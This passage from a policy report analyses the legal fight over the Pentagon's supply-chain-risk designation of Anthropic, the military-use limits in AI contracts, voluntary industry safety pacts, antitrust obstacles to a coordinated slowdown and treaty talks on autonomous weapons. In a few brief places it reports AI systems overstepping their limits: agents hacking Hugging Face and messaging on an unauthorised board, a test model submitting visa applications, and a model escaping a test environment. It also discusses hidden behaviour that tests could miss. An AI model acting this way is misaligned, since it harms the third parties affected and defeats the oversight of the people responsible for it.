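| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

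Section 3252 protects national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. To exclude a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. A Lawfare analysis calls the law's list of misdeeds "espionage verbs" that describe covert, hostile acts. Just Security published the view that using such a power to settle a disagreement over contract terms was an abuse.

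Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new model before it replaces the old one. Anthropic won on due process because Lin held that it should have had a chance to correct the memorandum's mistake before the government punished it.

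In court the government instead argued that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change that tests would miss. This concern is reasonable, since testers find it hard to rule out rare or concealed behaviour, but the government conceded that it applies to every developer's models. The only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. One reason given in the memorandum was Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

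That wording helped Anthropic's free speech claim. The government had to show that it would have taken the same steps even if the company had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly, and Lin decided that it had not. The two limits had been in force for about two years without alarming anyone, and the government threatened a designation only after the argument became public. She also thought the government's other conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. It had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, and it later discussed using Mythos in sensitive settings. A government might want a product from a supplier it finds difficult, but it would be unlikely to force a supplier it suspected of sabotage to provide more software.

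Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She objected to the wider penalties, especially the ban on unrelated business with defence contractors, which section 3252 does not authorise.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

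Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which upheld the designation. Much of it depended on the words "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. As quoted in Anthropic's later petition, the majority read "manipulate" in the neutral sense of arranging, operating or controlling something, and held that Anthropic's conduct mattered under the law regardless of its reasons (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On this reading, a supplier is a supply chain risk, even without a hostile motive, if it might design or run its product in a way that stops the Pentagon from using it.

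The majority then found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. He also wrote that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This is compatible with Lin's finding that the company cannot reach a deployed model, because it could still design the next one to block such work. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and treated any failure to consult Anthropic beforehand as harmless, reasoning that hearing from the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

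Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", in the words quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

The majority has a point that a commander whose software stops in battle is in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant harm. But unlike a hidden flaw, a limit announced during negotiations gives the Pentagon time to buy something else. Henderson's reading leaves it that option, while the majority's puts an open refusal in the same legal category as sabotage. Anthropic told the court that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors would now presumptively reach "every government contractor". That may overstate the result, since the Secretary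 must still have reasonable grounds, but a supplier of any restricted software could plausibly fall under the law.

Both rulings can be in effect at once. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from the department's work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. A company that makes missiles can therefore use Claude for its payroll but not in its work for the Pentagon.

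On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are little guide to how often it turns down requests for rehearing.

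### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Several of the clauses that other companies accepted refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, so their strength depends on those rules. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", the January 2023 version requires the Pentagon to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts, and to use them in line with the laws of war. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems, such as supervised defences that protect a base or ship from incoming missiles, are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it when the military need is urgent.

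Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare ruled out a use that Pentagon policy allows, since the policy permits weapons that find their own targets if they pass the tests and the review.

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 text as the rule, but the Secretary can amend it without a supplier's consent.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI published some of its contract language soon after announcing its Pentagon deal. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, with some limits. The Pentagon may not use it to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to take over other high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person. Both clauses only repeat restrictions that already apply. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to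 approve each strike, the weapons clause may leave the Pentagon free to do what Anthropic had refused to support.

If the Pentagon breaks its own policy, the clause does give OpenAI a contractual complaint that an outsider would not normally have. OpenAI has also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it. If a court agreed, a later Secretary could loosen the directive for other suppliers' models but not for OpenAI's.

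OpenAI strengthened its surveillance language in early March, after critics objected that the original relied on existing law. The revised text bars the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so this clause seems to prohibit something that the law permits. The revision comes much closer to Anthropic's limit, but it also includes a statement that it is consistent with applicable law, so government lawyers could argue that it adds nothing to existing law. Because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, it also does not protect Americans whose data an analyst collects while looking for someone else.

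In its national security principles of 8 July, OpenAI described its contracts in firmer terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles as barring use of OpenAI's technology for "mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions". Each reads as an outright ban, with no reference to what the law requires. But the principles are OpenAI's description of its contracts, and only the contracts bind the Pentagon. Unless the parties have since changed the weapons clause, the July wording is stricter than the clause itself.

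The scope of the July bans also depends on how one reads their main words. A model that ranks targets for a drone may or may not "direct" it. Surveillance of a few thousand protesters might not count as "mass", and surveillance of foreigners abroad is not "domestic". Anthropic's surveillance limit did not cover foreigners abroad either, since it protected only Americans.

OpenAI put more weight than Anthropic on technical protection, which it called a safety layer. In an internal memorandum published by The Information, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was not impartial, as a rival who had just lost the business, but the difficulty he described is real. A safety layer can stop a prohibited use only if it detects one, and the customer may want it to stop very little. The Intercept reported from contract records that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse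 requests (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The request does not show what OpenAI delivered, but it suggests that the Pentagon was negotiating over the model's refusals as well as the written terms. A written ban loses much of its technical support if the supplier trains the model not to refuse.

Google's terms for classified work, as the press reported them in April 2026, permit any lawful government purpose. They reportedly state that the system is not intended to be used, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But they give Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. If the reports are accurate, this is the weakest of the three arrangements, because "should not" is softer than "will not", "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much oversight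 is enough, and Google cannot block a use that the government considers lawful.

The companies' limits cover nearly the same subjects, and the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic ruled out, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The limits differ more in who decides what they mean. When a clause follows existing law and policy, the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to judge whether a use complies, and their judgement is usually final. Anthropic's clause would let the company say that an operation had broken the contract even if it was lawful.

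### Who should set the limits

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This position rests on the argument that a government, unlike a company, answers to voters. A more practical argument is that armed forces plan operations around their equipment and need to know beforehand that it will work. A dispute over the meaning of "surveillance" could delay an urgent operation even if the company eventually agreed that the use was allowed.

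Michael also argued on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that a model is a risk to the whole supply chain if the Pentagon's weapons suppliers may not use it for weapons development (Freedom Bunker). He said Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management as well. Both exclusions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations. He may have meant the terms for ordinary commercial customers, which could matter to a weapons maker that buys Claude for its own engineers but do not explain why talks over the Pentagon's own contract failed.

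Critics of the Pentagon reply that a condition of sale is not a veto, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and according to the analysis in Lawfare, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". This argument holds up well as long as other suppliers accept the Pentagon's terms, as OpenAI did the same day. But if every developer of a leading model imposed the same limit, the companies could together deny an elected government a capability that the law allows it to have, and the complaint about vetoes would be much harder to dismiss.

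Some people with military experience disagree with Hegseth. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did a group of former national security officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

A company that refuses must be able to survive the lost business. Before Lin suspended the orders in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner had moved work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It survived and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller supplier might fail before it could win in court. Lin concluded that the government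 had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, so the designation may discourage other suppliers from asking for limits even if the full D.C. Circuit overturns it.

The Pentagon still got a capable model after Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal may have improved the terms. The dispute drew public attention to clauses that suppliers and armies usually settle in private, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause within days. This modest gain depended on publicity. If the dispute had been over a classified contract that neither side could discuss, the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without anyone outside noticing.

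Many of these difficulties are reasons to set the limits by law. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, so a supplier could not win a contract by offering weaker terms. Companies would no longer need to claim authority over military decisions, and Hegseth's objection would be met because elected representatives would have set the limits. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Amodei has called for regulating all American developers of frontier models, while the administration has preferred to promote growth, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

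A company gives up little by supporting legislation while no bill is close to passing. Congress has mostly asked for information so far, and a current Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. An American law would not bind other countries' forces, which is one reason for talks on a treaty. In the meantime, a supplier that thinks a lawful use is dangerous can only bargain over its contract or decline to sell.

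Legislators would face the same problems of wording as the companies. A ban on mass surveillance would have to say whether it covers data that an agency has lawfully bought, how many people make a search "mass" and whether foreigners count. A ban on autonomous weapons would need an exception for missile defence. The law would also have to give someone outside the Pentagon access to records of the Pentagon's use of its models. Otherwise it would share the main weakness of Anthropic's contract, which prohibited two uses that the company had no way to see.

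## Safety standards agreed between AI companies

A shared standard can ease the pressure to be first, because a precaution puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to take it too. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model is a month ahead of its closest competitor. If it alone spends three months on extra tests, it reaches the ministry two months after that competitor, but if both companies have to run the tests, it still gets there a month ahead.

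A written standard also makes it easier to notice when a company cuts corners, because the company can no longer claim that it tests in its own way. A ministry buying a model could reject any that did not meet the standard, and a judge could ask whether a developer whose model caused an accident had taken the industry's usual precautions. Usual precautions are not always enough in law. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them either.

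A safety standard does little if the penalty for breaking it is too small. Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by skipping the tests. To remove that incentive, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must be at least $200 million. The penalty therefore has to be at least $250 million if inspectors have an 80% chance of catching the company, and $2 billion if they have a 10% chance. A scheme with weak checks needs very heavy penalties, but the AI companies' agreements so far have no fixed penalties.

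### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

| | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Leading American developers | The British and South Korean governments and 16 companies, later 20 | President Trump and six American companies |
| What it requires | Sharing research and warnings | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
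| Who checks | No outside body | Each company, and anyone who reads its framework | An auditor that the company hires |
| What follows a breach | No set penalty | Bad publicity | No set penalty |
| Rule on military or surveillance use | None | None | None |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The industry association publishes papers on testing models and funds safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that discovers a new way around its model's safeguards can therefore warn its competitors before attackers use it on them. But a member that learns a rival's model has broken out of a test environment doesn't have to delay releasing a similar model.

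The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, go further. Companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

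METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. xAI had produced only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework that August. Most signatories published something, including several that had no policy of this kind before Seoul. A sizeable minority did not, and they faced no formal consequences.

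It is harder to tell whether companies have kept the promises in the frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was meeting them. Under the commitments, companies should be transparent with the public but may withhold sensitive commercial information, and no institution is responsible for settling such disputes.

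Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can also keep the promise by choosing lenient ones. Even the promise not to deploy has weakened. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company can end a delay because it no longer has a lead over its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment it signed in Seoul.

Voluntary commitments also depend on politics. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to President Biden (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop cites an earlier MIT Technology Review assessment that found more progress on testing and cybersecurity than on public reporting and ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies already had commercial reasons to test and secure their systems,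 so the pledges may have had the least effect on the measures that were most against their commercial interests.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend). The areas listed are "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Companies must also prevent their models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways", which OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

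An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Banks and public companies have similar arrangements. The committee could be useful when managers want to release a model over their safety staff's objections, because the objections then reach people who did not set the launch date.

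Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether the public will see the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or method. A company can therefore hire a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor tests and announce that the company has passed.

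Officials and the six companies set dates on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December. Each also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

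These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and until then they will have to judge each company by its own rules. The January deadline also leaves very little time to develop good standards, so companies may meet it by writing down what they already do.

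The Accord places the same modest burden on all six companies, but it does little to reduce the pressure to be first because it has no rule about when a company must delay a release. If an auditor found that a model's monitoring did not work, the company would have to fix it, but under the Accord it could release the model in the meantime. Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside the agreement.

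A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

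One of its leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. He will build the system through which companies report breaches and other failures. A company might hesitate to send an embarrassing report to an official who also negotiates its military contracts.

The detailed standards may come from the companies themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027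 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Comparing a purely voluntary body of AI companies to FINRA is misleading. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government commission supervises it. A broker expelled by FINRA largely loses the right to do business, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

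### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a given country develops AI above a certain level of capability, which would restrict training as well as deployment.

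Many signatories did not want an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. Others were more alarmed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, comparing rapidly self-improving AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

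Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 12 September, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the proposal's three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with lasting access to a company's systems and training, much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on development. Finally, democracies would seek a verified agreement with other governments, including China's.

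The common standards could work as checkpoints. For example, developers might agree that a model able to break into a certain share of well-protected systems must pass two named alignment tests before anyone deploys it or trains it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to build better AI. A checkpoint tied to capability would affect the leading developer first, but that developer would know that its rivals faced the same checkpoint when they caught up, so stopping there would not mean giving up its lead for good.

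An AI company can commit to embedded evaluators without first reaching an agreement with its competitors, as Anthropic did. OpenAI then promised to do the same, and outside evaluators have since begun work there.

An evaluator working inside a company can see things that an annual auditor would miss. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and someone with live access to the system might have noticed. But an evaluator helps the public only if it can report its findings without the company's permission, and the company still chooses which evaluators to admit. In the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI made these pledges, there were reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to their new models.

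### Objections from Meta and the administration

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested three days after Amodei's essay that the industry did not need to slow down together. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He later praised the Accord as "a significant positive step". This praise is consistent with his earlier position, because the Accord starts from the idea that each company is responsible for "its own technology" and does not ask companies to coordinate a delay.

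The pauses of 2026 partly support Zuckerberg's argument, since Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped work without a formal agreement. But the pauses were too short to show whether a company would accept the long delays that a shared rule is meant to ensure.

Trump objects to slowing down at all. According to Axios, he said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the day he signed the Accord he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and helps lead the task force, suspects that large companies want to use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

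Safety standards could put small companies at a serious disadvantage. An audit that costs $10 million hardly matters to a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of one with $50 million. Anthropic and OpenAI answer that the strictest rules should apply only to the biggest developers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in June limiting these rules to companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and are also large by financial measures, one of which is $500 million from AI. Such a limit would protect small companies from the cost, but it would not stop the largest ones from agreeing to compete less with each other.

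### Which agreements could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Others, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", regardless of any good effects. Holland & Knight warn that a promise between AI companies to slow down together could be illegal per se, because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

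Good intentions may not protect a safety agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. An AI company would be making much the same argument if it told a court that competition makes models unsafe.

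The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can probably share technical warnings about attacks, or develop a common test and let each company decide how to act on the results. A joint promise not to release any model that fails the test is riskier, and agreeing on a release date or a cap on computing power is riskier still. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is safer but does little to reduce the pressure to be first. A writer in Lawfare calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

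*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) mentions a relevant European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to slow down would also be competitors deciding together how quickly to improve their products, although they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a beneficial one.

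Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to people who pay for subscriptions. The complaint relies on public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely praise the same idea. Even a weak case may make company lawyers nervous about the next joint meeting.

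Those worries predate the lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working with competitors would attract regulators, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 2026, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

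Antitrust officials have mostly replied that safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, invited any company with a concrete concern to a meeting. Under the department's business-review process, a company can describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it, but a favourable letter would not stop consumers from suing. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance, and Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. According to Mondaq, that statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate on pace or release dates.

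Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver. A law could go further and order the delay itself. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, compares several ways to make developers stop when one of them discovers a dangerous capability: relying on public pressure, having the developers agree to pause, having them hire a single auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests, and requiring tests and pauses by law. Under such a law, companies would not have to agree on anything with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. But an administration opposed to slowing down is unlikely to ask for such a law.

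### How a promise becomes a legal duty

States have begun to turn parts of the voluntary standards into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the ones they promised in Seoul. A company that ignores its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small next to a $200 million contract, but the loss of trust from a public case could hurt the company more than the fine.

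With SB 315, Illinois added a requirement for independent verification of companies' key disclosures (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for hacking skill before employees use it. An auditor could ask for the test results and access records, and might find that employees had started using one model a week before its tests. Without an audit, the state would probably learn of this only from a whistleblower or after an accident. In the earlier calculation, the audit raises d, the chance of catching a breach, so a smaller penalty can deter it.

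Such an audit compares a company's conduct with its disclosures, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The result also depends on the auditor. In September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for a California bill, AB 1405, that would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. He also supported SB 813, which would create a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks. The Accord has neither safeguard, though according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

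OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. It suits large developers, which would rather follow one set of rules than 50, but it also stops companies from escaping the rules by moving to another state. Anthropic has proposed a stronger federal law with mandatory outside audits and an agency that could block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk. That power would directly address the gap in the Accord, since a company could not release the model while fixing the problem.

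Enforcement has begun in a small way. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

### Military and surveillance uses

None of the three agreements between companies forbids or limits autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They deal with dangerous capabilities, misuse by criminals and models that act without permission. The Accord's rule against hacking in "unintended ways" would cover an agent that attacks a hospital during a test, but not one that breaks into a foreign network because a ministry told it to, since the ministry intended the attack.

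The Accord's monitoring promise has no stated exception for military customers, so in principle it covers the models they use, but a developer may be unable to keep the promise. When the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic could not see the prompts, and an auditor it hired would presumably have seen no more.

State laws don't cover most of this area either. California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Lehane argues that states should not have to manage significant national security risks, and would prefer that federal experts with access to classified systems do so. There are good reasons for this division, but until Congress passes a law, fewer rules apply to the most secret uses than to any others.

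The existing limits are in individual companies' policies and contracts, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and antitrust law makes it risky to turn them into a common standard. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court treated this as an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers said that better pay would help their clients. AI companies that jointly refused to sell the Pentagon a model for mass surveillance might have a stronger defense because they would not be asking for more money, but they would still be competitors agreeing to withhold a product from a government customer. It is safer for a company to publish its terms and let others decide independently whether to copy them, but then any of them can drop the terms when a large contract comes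 up.

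## International rules for military AI

No company or national law can bind foreign armies, so governments have tried to agree on limits in several forums. The outcome in each forum depends heavily on how many countries it takes to block a decision.

Suppose five states grade limits on a weapon from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban), and the strictest limits they would accept are 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. If all five must agree, the treaty can be no stricter than 1. If any three can adopt a treaty, it can be as strict as 6, but the two states that find this too strict will probably stay out. Real diplomats also trade favours and apply pressure, but they still have to choose between a strong text and a widely accepted one.

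| Forum | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Any of the 128 parties can block a decision | Two more years of work on an instrument that may not be binding (November 2026) |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states | 163 states backed a call to negotiate (October 2026) |
| REAIM summits | Each state decides whether to sign | About 35 signatories, without the United States and China (February 2026) |
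| Political Declaration | Each state decides whether to endorse an American text | Nearly 60 endorsements by the end of 2024 |
| US–China talks | The two governments agree | A spoken understanding on human involvement (November 2026) |

### Consensus in the weapons convention

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols that bind only the states that accept them. But the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a state can block a protocol even though it would not have to join it. It may want to because the protocol would still make the weapon harder to defend in public, sell, or use alongside allies who had joined.

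The parties also decide procedure by consensus. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, such as campaign groups. So the parties met informally, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

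The parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2021 they failed to agree on treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others objected. In 2023 they agreed that a group of government experts would draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind. Because an instrument can be a treaty or just a declaration, both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept this wording and take part.

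The convention's record gives little reason to expect speed. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a report by The Guardian, notes that it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to an unofficial transcript. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply to such weapons, and requires control and human judgement in their use. It also lists ways to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime and to keep people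 accountable.

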